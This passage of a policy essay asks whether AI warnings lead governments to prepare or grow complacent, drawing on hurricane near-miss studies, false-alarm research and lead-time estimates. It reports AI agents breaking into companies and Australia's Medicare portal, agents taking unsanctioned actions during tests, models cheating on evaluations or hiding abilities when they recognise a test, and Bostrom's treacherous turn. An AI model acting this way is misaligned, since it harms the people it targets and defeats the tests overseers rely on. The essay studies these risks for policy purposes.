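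Leicht also worries that the first shock to catch the public's attention will be about something marginal. It might be a deepfake video in which a politician appears to say something that panics the stock market. He regards the intense media coverage of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a similar reaction to a fairly minor technical event. By the time a later shock involves the real danger, parties will have taken positions, legislatures will have passed bills, and most people will have made up their minds.

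The events of 2026 only partly support Leicht's view. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents did little damage, yet they reached the press and the Senate, and people knew that AI was responsible. The alarm over Claude Mythos came before any catastrophic attack, and hacking is not a marginal danger. The official response, however, was much as Leicht would have predicted. CISA's shorter deadline and Britain's repairs to its own systems may have been sensible, but neither restricts what a model can do or who can use it.

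His claim that only the first shock really matters is harder to accept. Successive American administrations have rewritten existing rules on pathogens, and the 2026 policy replaced documents from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

The Maginot Line is also a slightly strange example of a response to a wake-up call, because the French parliament had voted the money for it by 1930, three years before Hitler took power. The growing threat sped up an existing plan. Some people who think about AI policy take much the same lesson from the Iraq war. From the late 1990s a group of American conservatives had pressed for the removal of Saddam Hussein, but George W. Bush ran for president promising a "humble" foreign policy, and early in his term they were one faction among several. Iraq had no part in the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the public wasn't calling for an invasion. But the attacks seemed to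 confirm the group's general view that hostile states were an intolerable risk, and several of its allies, including Vice-President Dick Cheney, already held high office. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found none of the weapons programmes it had used to justify the war.

On this account, a government's response to a shock depends heavily on who has a plan ready and access to the president, and less on what the shock showed. An AI disaster might benefit people who want to limit frontier models or, equally, people who want to build them faster than China does.

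The Iraq war does not fit Soares's argument well, because it shows a government doing a great deal after a warning. The attacks of 2001 killed about 3,000 people, a tiny fraction of Covid's toll, and led to a war within eighteen months. The pandemic led to a halt to some research grants, but only after more than five years. Perhaps people respond far more fiercely to an enemy than to a disease. If so, an AI-assisted attack by a hostile group might provoke drastic measures, while an accident inside a company might provoke very few. This is only a guess based on two cases.

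A plan that is adopted late can still be a good one. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), who has written for years about risky virology, points out that most of the seven outcomes in the new American policy had already appeared in the Fink Report of 2004, which he calls excellent and neglected. In its 2012 policy, the American government used much the same list to pick out projects for special oversight, but it did not ban funding for them outright until 2026. Readers of Soares's post mentioned the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, as another case of a government responding well to a threat.

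Leicht would have to reconsider his view if investigators quickly traced a modest harm to AI and the government responded with rules for the models themselves. Iraq would be a less convincing precedent if a shock led to measures that addressed its cause and that no faction had already been promoting. Leicht's advice is for people who don't expect events to go that well. He wants far more investment in identifying AI's role in a harm before public attention fades. He also wants today's AI policy groups to ally with the trade unions and AI ethicists they have neglected, because the unions and ethicists may well lead the debate after the first shock.

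## The view that familiarity with AI makes governments complacent

People who fear complacency make a stronger claim than Soares, who expects one more warning to change very little. They think a country that follows AI closely could end up worse prepared than one that ignores it, if every advance that passes without disaster looks like evidence that AI is safe.

### Bostrom's scenario

The best-known case for this view is a story. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), imagines AI spreading over years or decades into trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. It mostly works well, but a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame bad judgement by the AI. Some people call for regulation, others for smarter systems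 that would make fewer such mistakes. Developers build the smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. Meanwhile a group of researchers makes progress on a general AI, and people reason about it roughly like this:

1. Early AI systems caused harm because they judged situations badly.
2. Smarter versions of those systems caused less harm.
3. So the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.
4. The new general AI is smarter than anything before it, so it should be safer still.
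5. Its developers have tested it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment), and it behaved better and better as they made it smarter.
6. So they can let it out.

In the story the accident figures are accurate. The argument breaks where people generalise from them to all AI. A truck that crashes was trying to stay on the road and failed, and more intelligence cures that kind of failure. A very capable AI is dangerous for a different reason, which is that it may succeed at something its makers did not want. Write the harm to expect from an AI of capability *c* as

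*H*(*c*) = *E*(*c*) + *G*(*c*),

where *E* is harm from mistakes and *G* is harm from the skilful pursuit of goals that people do not share. *E* falls as AI gets smarter. *G* stays close to zero while people can easily stop the AI, and rises once they can't. If every system in use is still weak, the accident record measures only *E*, and no amount of it will show where *G* starts to climb.

The sandbox test can miss the problem because a weak AI that people can still switch off has the same reason to behave well whether its goals are good or bad. If it would pass either way, the developers can't infer its goals from a pass. Bostrom calls the moment when an AI with bad goals stops cooperating the *treacherous turn*. He adds that an AI might even malfunction so that the engineers who study the failure put too much trust in their next design. The AI need not plan any deception from the start.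 One whose goal is to make its sponsor happy will give helpful answers and earn money until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* recounts the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's 2016 objection that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, much as people find it hard to keep up their lies. If he is right, an AI with bad values would probably reveal them while it was still weak. One reason to doubt this, according to the same entry, is that many tasks reward an AI for being more capable in general, but few reward it for having good values.

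Driverless cars fit the first half of Bostrom's story, since by their operators' figures they injure fewer people than human drivers do. General-purpose models have not followed it. The agents behind OpenAI's break-ins of 2026 were far more capable than the chatbots of 2022, which carried out no such break-ins. An official who judged by those incidents would be unlikely to conclude that smarter AI is safer.

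Some of the reasons the last worried person in the story is powerless also have little to do with familiarity. By then large industries depend on AI, governments see it as vital to their economies and armies, and developers have invested too much to stop. Even a frightened government might give in to these pressures, so the sceptics' explanation accounts for part of what happens in the story.

### Near misses

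Bostrom offers no data, but management researchers have tested a small piece of the idea, usually with hurricanes. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) examines how people prepare for a storm after an earlier near miss. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), about 100 people in the first experiment, some of them MBA students, imagined that they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to insure it against floods. The researchers told one group nothing about earlier storms, another that the area had had a near miss the year before, and the rest that it had had near misses three seasons in a row.

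People who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance, and in some cases none, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. In a further experiment, they were also less willing to evacuate. Professional risk experts made the same choices as members of the public, which suggests that government specialists may not be immune. Dillon said that people may accept that luck saved them and still come to see the good outcome as more certain. However, the groups were small, and nobody had a real house or real money at stake.

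How people respond to a near miss depends largely on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for households facing a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the two interpretations "resilient" and "vulnerable". Residents may decide that their street is safe if a storm leaves it untouched, but they are more likely to think about the next storm if a tree falls where somebody usually parks.

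Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that a harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, which led them to take fewer precautions, but didn't change their appetite for risk. In *Close encounters*, Dillon suggests that a near miss changes how bad people imagine the disaster would be, but not much how likely they think it is. On either explanation, repeating the odds to a relaxed minister will not achieve much, and describing what the accident nearly did should work better.

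The effect of a near miss may not last long. Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) found in a field study and two laboratory experiments that concern rises after a failed terrorist attack, as it does after a successful one, and then declines over time. In *The Perception of Terrorist Events to Improve Risk Communication*, a summary of her research on terrorism, Dillon-Merrill says that reading a near miss as a sign of vulnerability encourages precautions, "at least initially".

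Evidence from real near misses is thinner. In 2019 forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian, then a storm of the strongest category, to hit Florida, but it never made landfall there. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2024), de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues telephoned 871 residents of flood-prone areas as the storm approached and questioned 255 of them again some months later. Those 255 were less worried about flooding than they had been during the threat, as would be expected once the hurricane had gone. To show complacency, the researchers would have needed to know whether these people were also less worried than before Dorian formed.

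Relaxing after a near miss can also be reasonable. In the insurance experiment, participants already had information pointing to a high risk, so last year's luck gave them little reason to revise their estimate. With AI, nobody knows how often a close call ends in catastrophe, so each harmless one is evidence that the risk is lower. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that half of all close calls end in disaster or that one in fifty does. After five harmless ones, the official should put the chance of the higher rate at about 3%. This reasoning is sound if the sixth close call involves much the same sort of system as the first five, but an official who applies it to a model several times as capable is repeating the mistake in Bostrom's story.

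### False alarms

Governments might also start ignoring warnings because earlier ones proved false, which is known as the *cry-wolf effect*. Tornado warnings are a good test of this effect because American forecasters issue many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms.

The economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other differences between the storms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where more of the recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio (a typical difference between places) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

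The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have since raised their threshold for warnings, so they issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons sees merit in the change despite those drawbacks. Anyone who warns about AI faces a similar choice between more false alarms and more missed threats.

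Surveys have mostly not found that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys about tornado warnings, with 4,162 respondents in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took shelter. People also judged that share poorly, and those who thought it was higher were, oddly, more likely to take shelter. Results elsewhere are mixed, and at least one other survey found that behaviour did vary with a county's actual false-alarm rate. For hurricanes, *Close encounters* cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state after many people had evacuated. When Hurricane Fran approached later that season, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave.

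These findings are hard to fit together. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which are better evidence than people's reports of what they do, but we can't tell from a death toll why people failed to take cover. If residents have little idea how many local warnings were false, distrust of the warnings can hardly be the whole explanation. Perhaps broadcasters and local officials, who see every warning, pass them on with less urgency after a run of false ones. This is speculation, but if true it would matter here, because ministers and their staff are in a position more like the broadcasters' than the residents'.

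AI warnings also ask for more. It makes sense to act on a warning when

*p* > *C*/*L*,

where *p* is the chance that the warning is true, *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the loss that acting would prevent. Going down to the basement costs a family perhaps half an hour, so a warning that is right one time in four is well worth obeying. Holding back a frontier model could cost a country billions. The loss from an AI catastrophe would be far larger too, so the ratio may still favour action, but a government pays for a false alarm at once and in public. It would be easy to overstate how tolerant officials will be on the strength of how tolerant householders are.

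*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers who set thresholds for danger in their safety policies face the same problem. If a threshold triggers too easily, the policy loses credibility and people press for looser standards. If it triggers too rarely, harm builds up unnoticed. It may also take years to find out whether a warning about AI was false, whereas a tornado warning is proved right or wrong within the hour. A politician can call a forecast about AI wrong long before its date has passed.

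### Moving standards

People stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, as Yudkowsky thought they did with chess. Researchers call this the *AI effect*. A saying usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever machines haven't done yet. To someone who judges by that standard, AI always seems about as far from real intelligence as before, however much it can do.

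In experiments published in 2023, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI came to rate the qualities that machines seem to lack as more essential to being human. This does not show that they became less afraid of what machines can do, since people can easily change their view of what makes humans distinctive without losing that fear.

Changing the standard for intelligence can also be right. Playing chess well turned out to need much less general ability than many people had assumed, and the machine that beat the world champion could do nothing else. The habit does harm when a government waits for "real" intelligence before it worries. A model can find a flaw in a hospital's software whether or not anyone considers the model intelligent. Officials can test what a model can do without deciding whether it is intelligent.

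The run of AI successes in mathematics in October 2026 frightened people rather than convincing them that mathematics was easy. Christiano, for example, became gloomier. But he is a specialist who was already worried, so his reaction is weak evidence of how a typical minister would react.

### Quiet periods

Governments might also become complacent if AI progress seems to stall. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) argues that AI could reach a plateau, either because investors lose patience with the lack of profit or because current methods of building models stop working well. Without striking new products or new harms, politicians would lose interest in regulation, while companies would press for looser rules to revive progress. People would also take the lull as proof that earlier warnings were wrong, and would stop trusting the people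 who made them.

Danger could still build up during a plateau. Computing power would keep getting cheaper because other industries want it too, and whoever restarted progress could use all the added computing power at once. Leicht asks readers to imagine that developers had built the language models of 2024 when computing power was 100 times more cost-efficient. If its price halves every two years, a hundredfold improvement would take about 13 years, so a short lull would produce a much milder jump. Adoption could also jump. ChatGPT's early faults did little damage because hardly anyone depended on it. A new kind of AI arriving after a plateau would go straight into offices and services that already rely on AI, so its faults would matter immediately. It might also be dangerous in new ways that old safeguards would do little to prevent.

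The closest thing to a test is an online experiment on insurance. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2015) asked people to decide over many periods whether to insure against a hurricane. The researchers told them the probability and size of the loss and that neither would change, but some still dropped their insurance after a run of periods without a loss. A lull in AI progress would give people more reason to relax, because it might mean that the risk had fallen.

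Leicht's argument has not been tested, because AI progress has not plateaued. It is faster now than when he wrote two years ago. His advice doesn't depend on a plateau, however. He wants advocates to acknowledge in their forecasts that progress may stall, so that a stall does not discredit them, and he wants governments to build up staff who can follow the field in quiet years as well as busy ones.

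### Whether familiarity makes people less afraid

All four mechanisms could be real without making people less afraid of AI overall. Polls found Americans still uneasy about AI even as more of them used chatbots. Surveys like these can't show how familiarity affects people, since people who worry less about AI may use it more.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments in 2025, with 10,800 participants in all. They showed people news headlines about AI, some about catastrophic risks, some about present harms and some about benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, and no less worried about present harms. So reading about AI's dangers can raise concern, at least shortly afterwards. Government press offices and company launch events, however, usually present AI more positively.

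Understanding AI seems to have a different effect from using it. The marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found, also in 2025, that people who know less about how AI works are more willing to use it, partly because it seems magical to them. If knowledge makes people less enthusiastic about AI, a legislature that learned more about it might become more careful. Many policymakers already use AI daily, but that may not have the same effect.

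None of these studies followed the same people for years as AI became part of their lives, which is the process Bostrom's story depends on. The limited evidence gives little support to the idea that familiarity has calmed the public so far.

### From individuals to governments

Unlike a householder deciding whether to buy flood insurance, a government has many members, and some of them are employed to look out for threats. Dillon says the next step is to study group decisions. Researchers do not yet know which experience would prevail in a group where some people have lived through a reassuring near miss and others through a frightening one.

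Organisations seem to share the weakness to some extent. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers and organisations learn from obvious failures but tend to count near misses as successes. Tinsley has since written that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses from which the organisation could have learned, and blames basic psychology as well as bad leadership. However, a list of disasters is a biased sample because it leaves out the near misses that led to nothing.

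The best evidence from inside a government comes from NASA. Research described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* found that NASA recorded near misses better and used them more to improve its operations when its leaders stressed both safety and the importance of the project. The space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, launched in a period when staff reported few near misses. NASA's complacency therefore varied over time and depended a good deal on its leaders.

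A rule can make a government's response depend less on how its leaders feel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends an inspection team when a fault or error at an American nuclear plant raises the risk of reactor core damage far enough, whether or not anyone feels alarmed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* uses that response to define a near miss. As with Grace's fire alarms, somebody had to write the rule beforehand.

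Governments did not look very complacent about AI in 2026. The Five Eyes agencies became more worried about hacking as models improved, and CISA shortened its deadlines. But Claude Mythos could plainly find flaws in real software, and OpenAI's agents broke into real companies, so these events were closer to Dillon's "vulnerable" near misses, which put people on guard. The view's distinctive prediction is that governments become complacent after impressive advances that cause no harm, and researchers have yet to measure how governments respond to those. To test it, they would have to find officials cutting inspections, staff or rules after a harmless period, and then rule out other causes. A regulator that inspects less after a quiet year may have grown complacent, or a minister who wanted the industry to grow may have cut its budget.

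## What public advances reveal, what they hide, and how much time they leave

Even an official who never grew complacent could prepare only for dangers that the evidence pointed to. The hopeful view therefore works only if governments can learn from public progress roughly what AI can do, and early enough to act. Launches and benchmark records are good evidence that AI can do certain things, but much weaker evidence about dangerous abilities, stronger unreleased models, and how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

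### What a launch or a benchmark record shows

When a model solves a hard problem in public, outsiders learn a lower bound on what AI can do. The true limit is usually higher, because after a launch users find better instructions, connect the model to other software or let it work for longer. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that AI agents outperformed human researchers on AI engineering tasks of up to two hours and succeeded less often on eight-hour ones. The panel, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, called such results a floor because models had improved since the tests.

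Public results give a lower bound on what AI can do only if the test was fair. A company can stage a robot video, and a model may have memorised the answers to a public benchmark during training. Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, which leaves almost no room to tell a very capable model from a better one. The panel reports that the top score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, went from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A minister who saw only those numbers would know that progress was fast, but not whether the same models could help someone make a weapon.

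Outsiders can infer some dangers from ordinary products. A model that writes good software can probably find flaws in it too, so anyone who followed coding scores had some reason to expect that models would become useful for hacking. Biological dangers are harder to infer, because a model that answers exam questions well may not be able to help a novice through laboratory work. Companies advertise the abilities customers will pay for, and a full account of the dangerous ones might help people who would misuse them. Developers publish safety tests, but they mostly design the tests themselves. According to the UN panel, some disclosures are compulsory, but government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess to a common standard.

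A test can also mislead the people who run it. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which the panel calls *evaluation awareness*, and a model that does so could hide a dangerous ability and score too low. A model that cheats may instead score higher than its skill deserves. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes hacking tests in which the AI Security Institute caught every model trying to break the rules. Because scores can be wrong in either direction, officials can't fix the problem by adding a safety margin to every score. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports from the institute's pre-release testing that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

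### Stronger models inside the companies

The most capable AI model is often not publicly available. The AI Security Institute (2026) raised this in a letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, which his office published on 30 November. According to a summary of the letter in the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia, companies increasingly use their most powerful models in-house for months before release and may never release some of them, so governments and independent researchers may learn very late what AI can do.

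That same day, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, says that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power but still alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Nobody could have inferred this capability from the products on sale. The article also says that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Amodei confirmed part of this, writing that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks.

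Caution about releases therefore makes public progress a worse guide to what AI can do. If a company holds back a model because it is dangerous, a government that judges progress by launches will see little change, perhaps when it has most reason to worry. The model can also do a great deal of work inside the company without being released. The institute's letter cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, each researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour workdays every day. These are the companies' own estimates, as Inc. Russia notes, and outsiders often can't check them.

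Rival states may gain access to a model even if its developer keeps it from the public. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a *Financial Times* report that security at both companies is at or just below the third of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. So a foreign intelligence service might know more about an unreleased American model than most of Congress does.

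Anyone who reads the news knows that AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, but outsiders can't tell how much stronger they are, or at which tasks.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues described the evidence dilemma in February 2026 as a choice between the risk of acting too early and the risk of waiting too long. In July the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, put more weight on the risk of waiting. It wrote that policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make them. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). That slightly overstates the panel's findings, since the panel had just explained how much governments don't know. But governments do know that they are missing evidence, and they can act on that.

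The panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests harder tests in which models carry out tasks, methods for examining a model's inner workings, and monitoring and incident reporting after release, all of which produce evidence sooner. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that governments decide in advance what to do when the evidence arrives. Under such an if-then rule, which works much like Grace's fire alarm, controls would start automatically once a model had a specified capability. The rule works only if somebody tests the strongest existing model for that capability, and the agency may never have seen that model.

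The difficulty of the dilemma depends a good deal on which mistakes a government can undo. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways governments could lose all ability to restrain AI and sorts them by how reversible they are. Barnett, who works at MIRI, rates the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training such a model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running it takes only a few, and its files can fit on an ordinary hard disk. Even if the developer deleted it, other countries could not verify that no copy remained. He adds that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return has come.

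Barnett argues that lead time should be counted to the date a developer finishes training a dangerous model, which the public may hear about months later or never. If he is right, most people are counting to the wrong date. A government that watches launches will think it has until the model is released or someone does harm with it.

Barnett thinks that governments could keep their options open today by giving up relatively little, though his preferred system would put nearly all large clusters of AI chips under international monitoring. Early rules also have drawbacks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that the audits and risk assessments Amodei wants would be fixed costs that big developers can absorb and small ones can't. That would be a real loss, and once large companies benefit from a rule, it may be hard to repeal. Still, a legislature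 can repeal a bad law, while Barnett's irreversible cases have no equivalent remedy. That is a reason to act early on measures that mainly gather information, since they are easy to drop if they prove useless, but a much weaker reason to act early on everything.

### How far AI moves while a law is being made

The panel cites one study's finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The figures come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it, and its main figure is the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Press reports described this as a doubling of "task complexity", which is vaguer and sounds broader than what METR measured.

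The European Union's AI Act gives a rough idea of how long a major law takes. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024, about 39 months later. If tasks double in length every *d* months, then over *T* months they grow by a factor of

*g* = 2^(*T*/*d*).

With *T* = 39, a doubling time of seven months gives 5.6 doublings, so the length of tasks models can manage grows about 48-fold. A doubling time of four months gives 9.75 doublings, or about 860-fold growth. If models could manage one-hour tasks when the law was proposed, then by the time it took effect they could manage tasks that take between a little over a week and about five months of full-time work.

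Other rates of AI progress and other laws give very different answers. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the AI Security Institute first found that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 put the doubling time at under five months. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took about nine months from its introduction in January 2025 to the governor's signature that September.

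| Doubling time | Growth in 9 months | Growth in 39 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.8-fold | about 860-fold |
| 5 months | 3.5-fold | about 220-fold |
| 7 months | 2.4-fold | 48-fold |
| 8 months | 2.2-fold | 29-fold |

It is more useful to run the calculation backwards. Suppose a serious danger begins when a model can do a month of skilled work, about 170 hours, without help. A legislature that needs 39 months to act would have to start when the best models could manage tasks of three and a half hours, if that length doubles every seven months, or 12 minutes, if it doubles every four. Few politicians would vote to restrain a model because it can do 12 minutes of programming. A legislature that needs nine months could wait until models managed tasks of roughly 36 to 70 hours, depending on the doubling time, when the danger would be far easier to see.

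Secrecy shortens these times further. If a developer keeps the strongest model internal for six months before release, that model will be able to complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best public model can. A legislature waiting for the three-and-a-half-hour signal would see it with 33 months left instead of 39.

These figures assume that the doubling continues steadily for more than three years. The fastest and slowest rates in the panel's range differ by less than a factor of two, but after 39 months their results differ by a factor of 18. A shortage of electricity or chips could slow the trend, and AI that does AI research could speed it up. The trend has already sped up once, from a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 to 4.6 months since, according to the panel's chart. The slower rate applied while the EU was making its law, and tasks grew about 60-fold in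 that time.

METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained pieces of software work, and a model that can do tasks 860 times as long is not 860 times as dangerous. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, however long the model can work. The 860-fold figure is also large partly because of the scale chosen. The panel's chart also shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Over 39 months that comes to about 50 points, which sounds much less alarming. Neither figure shows when a particular threat will arrive.

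The AI Act may also be a poor yardstick. It is a very broad law that 27 countries had to agree on, and governments can do a good deal without one, as CISA did when it cut its deadline for fixing software flaws. Lawmakers can also apply what they learn during negotiations, as they did when they added rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's proposal lacked. But those rules began to apply only in August 2025, after the Act had entered into force, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, more than five years after the proposal. SB 53 also looks quicker than it was, because much of the argument had already taken place over a more demanding bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

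The calculation shows that a law which names particular abilities or sets fixed technical limits will probably be out of date when it takes effect, and that halving the time needed to respond can help more than a somewhat better forecast. But governments can't use it to work out how many months they have.

### What governments learn in private

Governments also receive private warnings about AI advances, and the encryption discovery shows this working fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic say in a joint statement, reported in ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, that they promptly told the American government about weaknesses their unreleased models had found. In early December the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to stronger encryption. The officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread,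 so they seem to have acted well before any attack. The companies chose whom to tell, and they are keeping their methods and the dates of new findings secret. That secrecy is sensible, since publishing everything at once might have helped attackers, but it prevents outsiders from working out how much lead time the government gained.

Britain's institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models before release, and a presidential order of June 2026 encouraged early access. Since developers usually hand over a model shortly before launch, a single test probably adds weeks of warning rather than months. Repeated testing adds more, because it lets officials estimate trends that advertising would never show them, such as the British figures for hacking tasks. Testers also see behaviour that no launch would reveal. In July 2026 the British institute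 ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute published its account a week later.

Companies give testers access to their models voluntarily, so testers can lose it. In September, for example, the White House wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models to come before the British tests. The reason given was that "they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the UK institute, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If the British tests are delayed by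 a few weeks, they may lose most of their value.

The American system is hard to judge from outside. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to give key documents to Protect Democracy, a non-profit that had sued for them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists a seven-page voluntary framework dated 31 July 2026 among the withheld documents. Some officials may be very well informed, but voters and allied governments cannot check whether they are.

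Legal duties to report are harder to withdraw. SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This duty is the most relevant to lead time because it covers unreleased models, so a summary could reach the state well before a launch. But the developer writes the summary, and the office may not have the staff to notice what it leaves out.

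European law can provide an even earlier signal. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching a set amount of training computation, or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. Officials then know that a large model is coming, but little about what it will be able to do. Developers can also voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign commit to submitting a detailed report on safety and security by about the time the model goes on the market, and to reporting serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These duties mainly cover models offered in Europe, so they may not apply to one that never leaves an American lab.

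Whistleblowers matter most when a company's own reports are incomplete. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and the EU has extended its general whistleblower protections to breaches of the AI Act. A worried engineer might give a government months of extra warning, but governments can't rely on that. The employees who doubt that their companies' strongest models are safe to release have reached the public mainly through a news report, which did not describe what those models can do.

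Evaluators inside the companies should see the most. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If a company keeps a model in-house for six months, an evaluator who sees it at the start could give nearly six months' more warning than its release would. But the arrangements are new and depend on the companies' consent. The evaluators' main power is to publish, and that doesn't oblige them to tell a government. Amodei has suggested that Congress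 make embedded evaluators compulsory. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has also called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.

Governments can still receive private information late, as Australia's did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages released to parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent had been asked to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, but used an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check.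 The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI may have taken almost two of those three months to find out what its agent had done, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that time. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, since its definition of a critical incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

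## Past threats that governments could see coming

The Australian government lost almost three months because nobody had told it about the break-in. Governments had years or decades of notice about many earlier threats, so their record on those threats is a better test of whether warning leads to preparation.

### The 2013 study

For the study it commissioned in 2013, MIRI asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how policymakers had handled events that resembled the arrival of AGI. He and MIRI agreed on six features that would make a past case a good analogy:

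1. The threat may become serious at a time that is hard to predict.
2. The world has very little experience of it when it arrives.
3. A good outcome may depend on difficult coordination between countries.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. A bad outcome would be a disaster for the whole world, and a good one would benefit the whole world.

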